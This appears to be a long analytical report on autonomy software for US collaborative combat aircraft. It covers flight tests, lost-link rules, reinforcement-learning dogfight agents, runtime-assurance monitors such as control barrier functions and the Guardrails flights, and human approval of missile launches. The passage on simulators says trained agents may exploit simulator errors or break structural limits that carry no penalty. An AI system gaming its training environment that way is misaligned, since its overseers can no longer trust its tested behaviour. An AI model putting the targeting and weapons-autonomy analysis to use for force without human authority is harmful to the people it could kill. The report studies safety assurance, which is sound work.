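If aircraft A takes intruder 1, which it can reach soonest, aircraft B must fly for 200 seconds to reach intruder 2. If A takes intruder 2 instead, the pair completes both intercepts within 120 seconds. The software needs the position, fuel and weapons of both aircraft to find this solution, and it gives each aircraft one assignment.

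The calculation is easy for two aircraft, and computers can handle it for dozens. Getting the aircraft to agree is harder. If each one calculates its own answer from slightly different data, both may chase intruder 1 and leave intruder 2 alone. One aircraft could decide for the whole group, but then the group needs a successor if the enemy shoots that aircraft down. A cruder fallback is to give each aircraft its own sector in advance. This wastes effort when all the intruders come from one side, but it works without communication.

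### Handing over to the flight controls

The mission software sends the flight control software a desired heading, altitude and speed, or a path to follow. The flight control software moves the control surfaces and throttle accordingly, and reports back how the aircraft is responding. The Navy and Shield AI tested this lower part first, in August 2025, four months before the patrol test, when they checked the control laws and basic behaviours for flying a BQM-177A autonomously.

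The mission software needs a realistic model of what the aircraft can do. In a level turn, the radius is *v*² / (*g* tan *θ*), where *v* is the speed, *g* is gravitational acceleration and *θ* is the bank angle. At 250 metres per second and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 3.7 kilometres, and reversing course takes about 46 seconds. If the software assumed an instant reversal, its predicted position for the aircraft at the end of the turn would be wrong by more than 7 kilometres.

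The flight software can refuse a turn that would overstress the wings or stall the aircraft, but it cannot detect whether a flyable heading leads towards the wrong target. It also needs a default, such as levelling the wings and flying a slow circle, for when the mission software freezes and sends nothing.

### A-GRA and the swapping of software

A-GRA, the US government's standard interface, applies at this handover. *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), from the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, describes a plan in which the aircraft's manufacturer integrates the separately bought mission software with its own flight software. The consortium behind A-GRA produced a development kit that suppliers use to write behaviours, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*.

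The main reason for the split is airworthiness, which means official confidence that an aircraft is safe to fly. Engineers have to show that the flight software keeps the aircraft under control in all the conditions it may meet, and they may have to repeat much of that work if the software changes. Tactics may have to change far more often, for example when an enemy introduces a new radar. If one program handled both flight control and tactics, engineers might have to show that the aircraft was still safe to fly after every new tactic.

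When the Air Force published the standard in July 2026, it claimed that suppliers could update mission software "without impacting airworthiness" (Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*).

The claim is reasonable if airworthiness means only that the aircraft can stay in controlled flight. A mistake in the mission software should not make the aircraft lose control, but it could still send a stable aircraft across a border or after an airliner, and certifying the flight software does not prevent that. New tactics therefore need their own testing, however quickly engineers can install them.

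The Air Force's early public claims for A-GRA went further than the evidence. On 12 February 2026, it announced that the standard worked across different aircraft and suppliers. The U.S. Air Force's *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture* (2026) said that Collins had started semi-autonomous flight tests on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI had started them on the YFQ-44A. But Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* noted that Anduril and Shield AI had not yet flown together. Shield AI was still expecting flights "in the coming months", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026).

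That first flight came within two weeks. Taylor (2026) reported on 26 February, in *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI*, that Hivemind had flown the YFQ-44A over the Mojave Desert. Shield AI said the software handled mission updates in mid-flight and demonstrated some initial behaviours.

Anduril has also reported a flight in which the YFQ-44A used two suppliers' software in turn. Hivemind and Anduril's own Lattice each completed tests before the aircraft landed, according to the company's account in Shephard Media's *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests*. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* reports that Northrop Grumman has done something similar with a test aircraft, the Model 437. Hivemind flew a combat air patrol and target engagement manoeuvres before control returned to Northrop's software, Prism.

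A mid-flight switch is good evidence that the interface works, because both programs must read the aircraft's data and send commands that its flight software accepts, and the aircraft must stay under control during the handover. The switch is much weaker evidence that the programs are interchangeable in combat, since it would look the same even if one were far better at intercepting intruders. Anduril also ran its own software on its own aircraft for half of its demonstration, and that is the easiest pairing to get right.

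Moving one program between different aircraft is a harder test. Open Arsenal, the Air Force's portal for such standards, summarises a magazine report on its A-GRA site that says Sidekick and Hivemind have each flown aircraft from both General Atomics and Anduril. This would be stronger evidence, but Hivemind had already flown General Atomics' MQ-20, so the statement could be true even if Hivemind had never flown a YFQ-42A.

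According to the same site, suppliers can move autonomy software between aircraft "in hours rather than months". That may be true of installing it, but the software also needs an accurate model of the new aircraft's turning, fuel use and sensors, and someone has to test whether its tactics still work. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the Air Force's experimental CCA unit, compares the software to "the pilot in the seat". Human pilots also have to retrain before flying a different aircraft.

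### What the flight tests covered

The tests differ in where the commander sat, how many aircraft were in the air and how much of the fighting was simulated.

| Date | Aircraft in flight | Who gave the orders | Combat element | Whose account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Two XQ-58As for each fighter | Pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E | Simulated air combat | US Air Force |
| December 2025 | Two BQM-177As | A virtual F/A-18 | Two simulated enemy aircraft | US Navy |
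| February 2026 | One YFQ-42A | An operator on the ground | "Combat-relevant tasks", not specified | General Atomics and Collins |
| February 2026 | One MQ-20 | An F-22 pilot in flight | Simulated threats | General Atomics |
| May 2026 | One MQ-20 | An F-35 pilot in a parked aircraft | Tactical manoeuvres | General Atomics |
| October 2026 | One YFQ-44A | An F-22 pilot in flight | Simulated combat tasks | US Air Force |

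The YFQ-42A flight lasted more than four hours. An operator switched on the autonomy mode from a ground console and then sent mission-level commands, according to Taylor in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*. General Atomics said that the aircraft carried out the commands "with high accuracy" but gave no figure. Four hours is long enough to expose software that crashes or slowly loses track of its position. We can infer less about tactics from the duration, because an aircraft can spend most of that time following simple instructions.

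The Navy also gave few results. It announced that the BQM-177As responded "according to their mission tasking", but didn't give the number of runs or successful intercepts. A Navy team leader called it the first flight of a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond the visual range of its remote-control operator. "Fully autonomous" here refers to the flying, since the aircraft had a remote-control operator and the virtual fighter assigned the task.

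Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reports that in October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave high-level directives in flight to a YFQ-44A, whose onboard software interpreted them and carried them out in real time. This is closer to the planned use than an order from a ground console, because both aircraft are moving and the pilot is busy. The flight still involved only one drone and no real opponent. Airforce Technology's *USAF F-16, F-15 pilots in human-machine teaming demo* describes the mid-2025 event, in which each pilot had two XQ-58A drones, but the XQ-58A is an older experimental aircraft, not one of the CCAs now in production.

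Flight tests of coordination between CCAs came later. In November 2026, Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that Hivemind had flown several CCAs in formation for the first time. The aircraft also carried out beyond-visual-range tactics, which are used when opponents are too far apart to see one another. The flights tested how the aircraft shared work as well as how each one followed orders.

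Almost all of these accounts come from the companies that sell the systems or the military services that are buying them. The Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center is somewhat more independent, because it is part of the Air Force but separate from the office that runs the CCA programme. Its staff collected data at an exercise with YFQ-44As in July 2026. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) reports that the aircraft flew alongside crewed ones in simulated scenarios, but much of the work concerned refuelling, loading weapons and relaunching the aircraft from a base in Nevada.

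Emerald Flag, a large exercise in Florida, should be a more demanding test of the software. UA.News notes that the exercise usually concentrates on airborne networks and command and control. A test with one drone and one fighter barely strains these systems, whereas a large exercise requires many aircraft to share the same links and work from the same picture of the situation. The Air Force had not released any results by early December 2026.

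### When the link is lost

An aircraft can tell that its link has failed only from the absence of messages, so engineers set a time limit after which it treats the link as lost. With a limit of two seconds, the aircraft may abandon its task whenever a turn briefly blocks its antenna. If the limit is five minutes, an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second will travel 75 kilometres on an order that may be out of date.

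Once the timer runs out, a remotely piloted aircraft starts its stored routine. According to George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, manufacturers and operators have used different routines, which makes it harder for air traffic controllers to predict where an aircraft will go. Controllers have to move other traffic out of its way, which is easier if the aircraft flies straight for a few minutes instead of turning at once.

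An aircraft with mission autonomy can instead continue its patrol, and can also try to reach the commander through another drone that still has a working link. Designers must decide separately for each function whether it may continue and for how long.

Weapons are the hardest case, even when an operator has already selected the target. If a pilot orders an attack and the link fails ten seconds later, just before an airliner appears next to the target, the pilot can no longer cancel the order. An expiry time would limit the danger by making the aircraft abandon the attack if it had not fired within, say, a minute. But a jammer could then stop some legitimate attacks by causing delay.

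The Air Force has published little about which of these rules a CCA follows. Shield AI says that Hivemind can reroute around no-fly zones, respond to unexpected conditions and complete missions "without human intervention". An aircraft would need these abilities when cut off, but the claim is a general product description, not the result of a lost-link test. The public accounts of the YFQ-42A, YFQ-44A and BQM-177A flights describe aircraft carrying out orders they received, and do not describe testers deliberately cutting the link. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* lists electronic interference and interrupted communications among the conditions that the Air Force still has to examine.

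Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knew that a CCA always flew home by the same route after two minutes without contact could jam its communications and wait along the route. Air traffic controllers, however, need to know in advance what the aircraft will do. The Air Force could meet both needs by loading one procedure for peacetime airspace and another for combat, but it would have to make sure that the aircraft never used the wrong one.

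The four CCAs needed permits and special precautions for their peacetime flight to Florida because the Federal Aviation Administration restricts where and when unmanned aircraft may fly over the United States. Joseph Trevithick, a journalist at The War Zone, thinks crewed aircraft probably escorted them, according to *UAV trợ chiến Mỹ tự bay gần 2.900 km*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới. If a drone stops communicating, an escort pilot can see what it is doing and warn controllers, and may be close enough to reach it over a short-range link.

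## Learned air combat and its safety limits

A behaviour tree works well for a patrol because engineers can write down in advance what the aircraft should do. That is much harder for a dogfight, a close-range fight in which each pilot tries to get into a position to shoot. Both aircraft keep changing speed, height and direction, and the same turn can win or lose the fight depending on the position it starts from. Some developers therefore use reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a numerical reward, instead of writing the tactics themselves.

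Programs trained this way have beaten expert pilots in simulators and have flown real fighters with people aboard. But a trained neural network is a very large set of numbers, and nobody can predict what the aircraft will do next by reading them. Engineers therefore add separate software that overrides the network when it is about to break a safety limit. They are still looking for a good way to test the network itself.

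### How software learns to dogfight

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes one such program in detail. Lockheed Martin built it for a 2020 contest in which DARPA had programs fight one another in simulated F-16s. Researchers call the trained program an "agent" and its rule for choosing actions a "policy".

The state is the agent's description of the situation. In the contest, it included the position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, the agent's own fuel and thrust, and the damage each side had taken. Each action set the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle, and the agent could change these settings 50 times per simulated second.

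In the contest, the reward was a score that depended on how much damage the agent did. An agent did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away (about 150 to 900 metres) and inside a narrow cone in front of its nose. The damage per second was (3000 − *d*)/2500, where *d* is the distance in feet. This is 0.2 at 2,500 feet and 0.8 at 1,000 feet, so an agent could do damage four times as fast at the closer distance.

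At the start of training, the agent flies almost at random. After each batch of simulated flying, the training algorithm adjusts the policy to favour actions that led to more reward. Lockheed's algorithm also gave the agent a bonus for varying its actions, because an agent with no incentive to explore can settle on the first manoeuvre that works and never discover a better one. The algorithm searched for the policy with the highest expected total of *r* + *αH*, where *r* is the reward at each step, *H* measures how unpredictable the agent's choice of action is, and *α* sets the size of the bonus.

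An untrained agent flying at random will hardly ever get its opponent inside such a narrow cone, so its score stays at zero and it has nothing to learn from. The Lockheed team therefore added smaller rewards based on expert knowledge of dogfighting. They trained three policies with different rewards, each suited to different situations, and a fourth policy to pick which of the three should fly at any moment.

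An agent that always trains against the same opponent may learn to beat only that opponent. In self-play, the agent fights copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, combined self-play with a curriculum of gradually harder fights. Training could use information about the whole battle, but each agent had to act independently after training.

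These agents won 80 per cent of simulated battles between teams of ten. However, the opposing aircraft chose at random whether to attack, seek a better position or flee, with fixed probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 per cent, whereas a real enemy would choose according to the situation. Self-play is also limited because an agent and its copy don't learn to counter a tactic that neither of them tries.

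### From the simulator to the aircraft

An agent trained in a simulator learns the simulator's physics, including its mistakes. If the simulated F-16 turns slightly too well at low speed, the agent may rely on turns that the real jet cannot make. The Next Web (2020) quoted Colonel Daniel "Animal" Javorsek, who ran DARPA's contest, as saying that "modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed." It also carried a warning that the contest's winner might have been exploiting such an error.

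Developers can reduce the problem by varying the simulated aircraft's weight, drag and response times during training, so that the agent can't depend on one exact set of values. They still need flight tests to find the remaining differences between the simulation and the real aircraft.

A simulator also penalizes only the mistakes its programmers anticipated. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, DARPA's early simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure. An agent in such a simulation receives no penalty for a turn that would tear the wings off, and the turn may give it a shot at its opponent. DARPA's team added the structural limits before real flights began.

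### Dogfights with people in the simulator and in the cockpit

Eight teams entered DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest in which the aircraft, guns and damage were all simulated. The teams began by fighting five programs from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, according to *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials* (Host, 2020). On 20 August 2020 the winning program, from Heron Systems, beat a human pilot 5–0, a score DARPA made public. The pilot, "Banger", had recently graduated from the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*.

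Lockheed's agent came second in the contest, but Pope and colleagues report that it also won 5–0 against a graduate of the same course, so Heron's win was probably not a fluke. But both agents received the simulator's own data about their opponents, without sensor noise. In Aviation Today (2020), Justin Mock, a weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event, said Heron's agent had "superhuman" aim but cautioned that it had perfect information about both aircraft. A human pilot has to keep the opponent in sight and judge its distance and speed. The scores don't show how much of the agents' advantage came from better tactics and how much from better information.

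DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force modified so that software can fly it. The programme skipped a planned stage of testing on smaller aircraft. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), agents from four developers flew the X-62A in December 2022 with a safety pilot aboard, using simulated weapons against simulated opponents. DARPA reported no major problems, but it noted "some differences compared to simulation-based results" without specifying them.

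The teams made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in that period (DefenseScoop, 2024). FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers updated the software overnight and flew the new version the next morning.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* quotes an Air Force officer saying that the teams started with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to offensive ones, and finally flew the two jets nose to nose. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That was probably their closing speed, which would put them 1.1 seconds from a collision.

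Two pilots sat in the X-62A in case something went wrong. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the pilots never had to take control from the software during the flights leading up to the dogfights. He refused to say who won the dogfights, which were against a human pilot, because the results are classified. Hefron said the agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but that doesn't settle who won in the air, where the agents had to respect structural limits and cope with a real aircraft.

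Public claims about these flights mainly concern safety. Breaking Defense (2024) relays a statement in a DARPA video that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight. Edwards Air Force Base, which hosted the flights, says they proved that aircraft can use this kind of software safely. That conclusion is reasonable, but the good safety record is partly due to the test procedures. Engineers changed the software so often that no single version can have flown all the tests, and the pilots aboard could have stopped a mistake before it became an accident.

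DARPA also wanted to know whether pilots would trust an agent to fly a dogfight while they concentrated on the larger battle. It described flights in two-seat L-29 training jets with cockpit sensors that measured the pilots' physical responses, which can give clues about whether a pilot trusts the software. These measurements have to be compared with the agent's reliability, because a pilot's trust is a good sign only if the agent deserves it.

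### Why combat beyond visual range is harder

The missiles that CCAs have launched in tests can hit aircraft much too far away to see. Combat at these distances is slower than a dogfight, so a person has more time to approve a shot, but it is harder for an agent to learn.

One reason is the delay between firing a missile and seeing the result. An agent in AlphaDogfight did damage as soon as its opponent was inside the cone, but a missile averaging 1,000 metres per second takes a minute to reach a target 60 kilometres away. An agent that acts 50 times a second makes 3,000 choices in that minute, and the training algorithm has to determine which of them affected the outcome.

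Li and Castor (2026), in *ML Prediction Models to Identify Novel Beyond Visual Range Tactics*, trained prediction models on data from simulated intercepts between two pairs of agents, including distance, altitude, speed and remaining missiles. One model predicted the winner with 87.8 per cent accuracy a minute into the engagement. This suggests that opening moves often decide the fight, though the model could also have done well if one side's agents were better than the other's.

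The agent also has to act on incomplete information, because its tracks of the opponents are only estimates. An infrared sensor, for example, measures direction well but distance poorly. The enemy can make the estimates worse with jamming or decoys, or by pretending to retreat and then turning back. An agent trained only against straightforward opponents will not have learned to anticipate such deception.

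These problems also make the simulator less trustworthy. The outcome of a dogfight depends heavily on how the two aircraft fly, which engineers can model well and check in flight. At long range, much more depends on radars, missiles and jammers, and the enemy keeps the performance of its equipment secret. A simulator can therefore be wrong in ways that no flight test against friendly aircraft would reveal.

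The web page for DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme (*AIR*) lists several of these difficulties among "previously avoided research dimensions". The programme covers real sensors, larger engagements, changing conditions, deception, and uncertainty about both enemy and friendly forces.

### Tests at longer range

The best-known European test of an AI agent in a fighter took place in May and June 2025, when the Swedish manufacturer Saab let Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, fly a Gripen E on three flights with a safety pilot aboard. According to the companies, Centaur flew the manoeuvres of a beyond-visual-range fight and told the pilot when to fire, and on the last flight the opponent was a real Gripen D. The missile shots were simulated. The companies announced no score, so the flights are evidence that an agent can fly such an engagement in a front-line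 fighter, but not that it would win.

The X-62A addressed part of the sensor problem in April 2026. Defense Daily's *X-62A VISTA Used AI For Practice Air-To-Air Intercepts* reports that it made 27 practice intercepts of a T-38 training jet in eight flights. The agent steered using live data from an infrared sensor in a pod under the aircraft, according to El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*, which also notes that the T-38 had a crew. This is an advance on 2020, when the agents got exact positions from the simulator. But *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) describes the goal as guiding the aircraft into an intercept position, which is only the beginning of a fight. The intercept count comes from the Air Force's test pilot school and Lockheed Martin, which makes the pod.

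AIR, DARPA's programme for long-range air combat, is at an early stage of flight testing. DefenseScoop (2022) reported its launch in November 2022, with a plan to start on F-16s. DARPA intends to move the AI agents to an unmanned combat aircraft later. On 16 July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying a standard F-16 that engineers had converted without changing the jet's core software. A pilot aboard can turn the agent on or off with a switch. The announcement describes the aircraft and its new equipment but gives no results against a real or simulated opponent. Brigadier General James Valpiani, then the programme's manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform in real war and how far people could trust it.

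In September 2026, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described mock dogfights by AI as routine and combat beyond visual range as the next step. Valpiani's successor, Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, told Shephard that testing would move from single aircraft to several at once (*AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*). STR's work on DARPA's AIR program runs through 2028, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *STR moves forward on DARPA AIR job to develop artificial intelligence* (2025).

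The evidence for learned air combat is therefore strongest for close-range fights, while the first CCAs carry missiles for longer-range fights. Hivemind flew several CCAs through beyond-visual-range tactics in November 2026, but carrying out a tactic is easier than beating an opponent who is trying to hide.

### A monitor that can overrule the agent

Ordinary F-16s already have a collision-avoidance system that can overrule the pilot. If the jet is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. This is an example of runtime assurance, in which a separate monitor overrides a controller if the controller's next action would break a safety limit. The monitor doesn't depend on how the controller chose the action, so it can supervise a neural network that nobody fully understands.

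A monitor that waits until the last moment and then takes over completely would be a nuisance in a dogfight, because pilots often fight close to the aircraft's limits. A control barrier function allows a more gradual approach. Engineers define a safety measure *h*(*x*), calculated from the aircraft's state *x*, which is positive when the aircraft is safe and zero at the limit. The monitor then requires

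d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*a* · *h*(*x*)

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the safety measure is changing and *a* is a positive constant. The measure may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it approaches zero. At zero it may not shrink at all.

Suppose the aircraft must stay above 500 metres, so *h* is its altitude in metres minus 500, and *a* is 0.1 per second. At 700 metres *h* is 200, and the maximum descent rate is 20 metres per second. At 550 metres the maximum is 5 metres per second. If the agent commands a descent of 60 metres per second at 700 metres, the monitor reduces it to 20, but it would leave a command of 10 unchanged. An aircraft that always descended at the maximum rate would take about 14 seconds to get from 700 to 550 metres, and would keep approaching 500 metres without reaching it.

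The constant *a* determines how late the monitor steps in. With *a* at 0.5, the aircraft could dive at 100 metres per second at an altitude of 700 metres. If it were flying at 250 metres per second and could pull up at no more than 4 g (four times the force of gravity), it would lose about 175 metres before levelling out. That would leave it 25 metres above the 500-metre minimum altitude, and a quarter-second delay in starting the pull-up would use up that margin.

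In a dive at 120 metres per second, the same pull-up would take about 255 metres of altitude. No command could then stop an aircraft 200 metres above the floor from crossing it. The monitor has to keep the aircraft out of such situations, so its definition of safety must account for what the aircraft can still do.

### The "Guardrails" flights

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. Its software, Guardrails, continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began the turn now. The aircraft's current state counts as safe if it could make the turn without breaking a limit. The safety measure, *h*ᵢ, is essentially the smallest margin along the predicted path.

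Guardrails is based on the theory of control barrier functions, but it doesn't check the inequality above at every step. It blends two commands:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command

While the aircraft is within its safe region, *λ* equals *e* to the power −*βh*ᵢ, where *β* is a positive constant. Far from any limit, *λ* is close to 0 and the pilot has almost full control. At the limit, *λ* is 1 and the backup manoeuvre takes over. The pilot can be a person or an AI agent.

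In September 2024 the team tested Guardrails on the X-62A in five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California. A human pilot, rather than an AI agent, flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits. Guardrails completed all 14 test points.

For one test the team set an altitude floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet (about 5,700 and 6,900 metres). The pilot tried to push through both, but the aircraft stayed between them. In another test the pilot flew straight at a geofence, a virtual boundary the aircraft must not cross. Guardrails turned the jet parallel to the boundary and held it there for about 25 seconds while the pilot kept trying to roll towards the forbidden side.

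The team set load limits of 0.2 and 4 g, but the measured load went outside them by fractions of a g. Guardrails capped the command correctly, but the jet's controls responded in a more complicated way than the team's model assumed. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against the altitude limits, and Guardrails activated earlier than necessary near the lower altitude limit.

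The overshoots are small, but they show that the mathematical guarantee covers only a simplified aircraft, which the team modelled as a single point with no wind acting on it. Engineers have to show separately that the real jet behaves enough like the model. They can add a margin for the difference, but this keeps the aircraft further from its limits than a pilot might like.

The flights are good evidence that Guardrails can restrain a stubborn human pilot, but weaker evidence that it can restrain an AI agent. A neural network could send rapidly changing commands that no pilot would, and these could reveal different faults in the monitor. An independent repeat of the flights would also be useful because Singletary runs 3Laws, a company developing this kind of software into products.

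### What a safety limit cannot check

Altitude and load suit this method because the aircraft can measure them and engineers can write each limit as a formula. The method can also cover separation from other aircraft, with *h* as the distance to the nearest aircraft minus the minimum allowed. But the aircraft must know where the others are and make assumptions about how they will move. A friendly pilot will usually help to avoid a collision, while an enemy may not. The Guardrails flights did not test separation, which Singletary and colleagues list as future work.

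There is no comparable formula for correct identification. Suppose engineers require a missile's target to be at least 10 kilometres from any airliner. If the software has mistaken an airliner for a bomber and no other airliner is nearby, the rule allows the shot, because the monitor measures the distance correctly but uses the same wrong label as the agent.

The legality of an attack is even harder to express as a limit. It can depend on what the commander knew or on whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, neither of which a sensor can measure. A monitor can still enforce some decisions that people have already made. For example, it could block weapon release outside an approved area or after an approval has expired, but it could not check whether the approval was right.

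### Testing for rare situations

Developers must rely on testing for anything that a formal limit does not cover, and the most serious mistakes may occur in situations that testers rarely encounter. If an agent completes *n* independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate under the same conditions is below roughly 3/*n*, so showing that failures are rare takes many tests.

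The X-62A flew 27 intercepts in April 2026. Even if none went wrong, they would show only that the failure rate is probably below about 11 per cent. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 intercepts without a failure, or almost 9,000 flights at the rate of those tests. Strictly speaking, the count would also restart whenever engineers retrained the agent, and ACE's engineers were updating theirs overnight.

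Simulation can provide a large number of trials. Hefron said that ACE's agents trained on "billions" of simulations, and a computer can easily repeat situations that would be too dangerous to fly. Simulation is a good way to find unlucky combinations of conditions that the programmers already know about, but it is much less useful for discovering conditions they left out, such as a new type of decoy.

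The statistical rule also understates the risk of failure in war, because it is valid only if future fights resemble the tests. An enemy who discovers that a certain manoeuvre makes the agent fail will use it as often as possible, so a failure that was extremely rare in testing could become common in combat.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to make this uncertainty explicit. The method uses test data to model how a system with a neural network for vision behaves, and calculates a minimum probability that the system stays safe. It then uses data from a new environment to estimate how likely it is that the model still applies there. The result might be 70 per cent confidence that the system will operate safely at least 99 per cent of the time. If the new environment looks very different from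 the old one, the 70 per cent confidence falls, but the 99 per cent stays the same.

This is more honest than quoting the 99 per cent alone. But the team tested the method only on simple simulated problems, such as a car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A fighter has far more sensors and can face far more situations. The method also needs data from the new environment, and the most relevant data for air combat against a particular enemy may not exist until the fighting has started.

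## Weapon release and the human operator

Testing cannot show that software will identify every target correctly in a war, so the US Air Force relies on a person to catch the software's mistakes. In its news release on the YFQ-44A's missile shot, published on DVIDS, the Air Force says that a human operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". The protection this gives depends on what the operator can see, how long they have to decide, and what they are approving.

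### From detection to launch

Suppose a CCA detects an unknown aircraft 100 kilometres away and should fire at a distance of 50 kilometres. The two fly towards each other at 250 metres per second each, so they close at 500 metres per second and there are 100 seconds between detection and launch. If the software needs 20 seconds to establish a steady track and 30 more to identify the aircraft, the operator has 50 seconds to receive the request, decide and reply.

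| Step | What software can do | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Search and report contacts | Decide where to search, then watch |
| Tracking | Combine reports into one track | Watch |
| Identification | Label the track as friendly, neutral or hostile | Accept or reject the label |
| Target selection | Propose a target | Choose the target, or approve or reject the proposal |
| Choice of shooter | Match an aircraft and missile to the target | Veto or change the match |
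| Permission to fire | Send a request and wait | Approve or refuse |
| Launch | Check the range and release the missile | Cancel until the missile leaves |
| Missile flight | Update the missile on the target's position | Watch, or call the missile off if its design allows this |

If an operator is distracted for a minute, the aircraft misses a shot when a human is in the loop and must approve each one, but it fires without review when the human is on the loop and can only veto.

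Permission can also go out of date. In the example, if the operator approves the shot after 30 of the 50 seconds, the two aircraft get 10 kilometres closer in the 20 seconds before launch. The operator therefore has to keep watching after approving the shot.

A missile averaging 1,000 metres per second would take 40 seconds to meet the approaching target. If its own radar began guiding it 15 kilometres from the target, the missile could receive corrections for the first 28 seconds but would guide itself without them for the last 12. The AIM-120 can receive updates in flight, but there is no clear public account of whether a CCA operator could use them to abort an attack.

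### Approving a target, an area or a mission

A pilot could give any of these three orders, and each could count as human approval:

- **A target:** "Fire at track 14." The pilot has selected one aircraft, and the software works out how and when to shoot.
- **A class of targets in an area:** "For the next ten minutes, fire at any hostile fighter inside this circle." The pilot sets the limits, but the software decides which aircraft belong to the class.
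- **A mission:** "Protect the tanker." The software also has to decide what threatens the tanker and whether shooting is the right response.

With the first order, the pilot can check one identification against other information, such as a report from another fighter, while with the second, the pilot approves shots at aircraft that may not have taken off yet. The chance of a mistake then depends on how many aircraft enter the circle. Suppose the software mistakes one neutral aircraft in 1,000 for an enemy, and the mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one mistake is about 1 per cent if ten neutral aircraft pass through, and about 18 per cent (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) if 200 do.

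The pilot has even less idea how much force will follow the third order, because the software might drive off one intruder without firing or shoot at six.

Under the US definitions, an aircraft that can only carry out the first kind of order with its weapons is semi-autonomous. One that picks its own targets under the second or third is an autonomous weapon system, even though a person gave the order. (US policy also sets a general standard of human judgment over the use of force.)

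The Air Force's wording leaves some doubt about which kind of approval it means. In a July release on DVIDS, it promised that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons". But in the same release General Dale White, who oversees major weapon programmes, says the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The statements are compatible if the pilot picks the target and the software handles the mechanics of the shot. However, "parameters" could mean an area and a type of target aircraft, in which case the software would select the targets.

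It is also unclear how long the promise will last. When CCAs began carrying inert missiles in February 2026, officials said that humans would keep authority over weapon release through developmental testing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year*. By July the Air Force was calling human oversight a "foundational principle" of the programme, with no end date. The later statement is stronger, but a principle the Air Force sets for itself is easier to change than a law.

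### What the missile firings showed

Unmanned aircraft were firing air-to-air missiles long before the CCA. According to TWZ's *Turkey’s Fighter-Like Kizilelma Drone Shot Down Aerial Target With Radar-Guided Missile*, the United States put Stinger missiles on a Predator drone in 2002. A Predator armed with them fired at an Iraqi MiG-25 fighter, which then shot the drone down. In a 2017 test, a Reaper destroyed a target drone with a Sidewinder, another short-range missile. Remote crews operated both aircraft, so there was little doubt about who had decided to fire. With the newer jets, it is harder to tell who made that decision, because their software can carry out more of the steps before a missile is fired.

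| Date of shot | Aircraft | Target | Human role, as stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late November 2025 | Kizilelma | Jet-powered target drone | An operator existed, but their part in the shot is unclear |
| December 2025 | MQ-28 | Jet-powered target drone | An operator aboard an E-7A approved the shot, according to Boeing |
| Announced July 2026 | YFQ-44A | Digital | An operator ordered the aircraft to engage the target |
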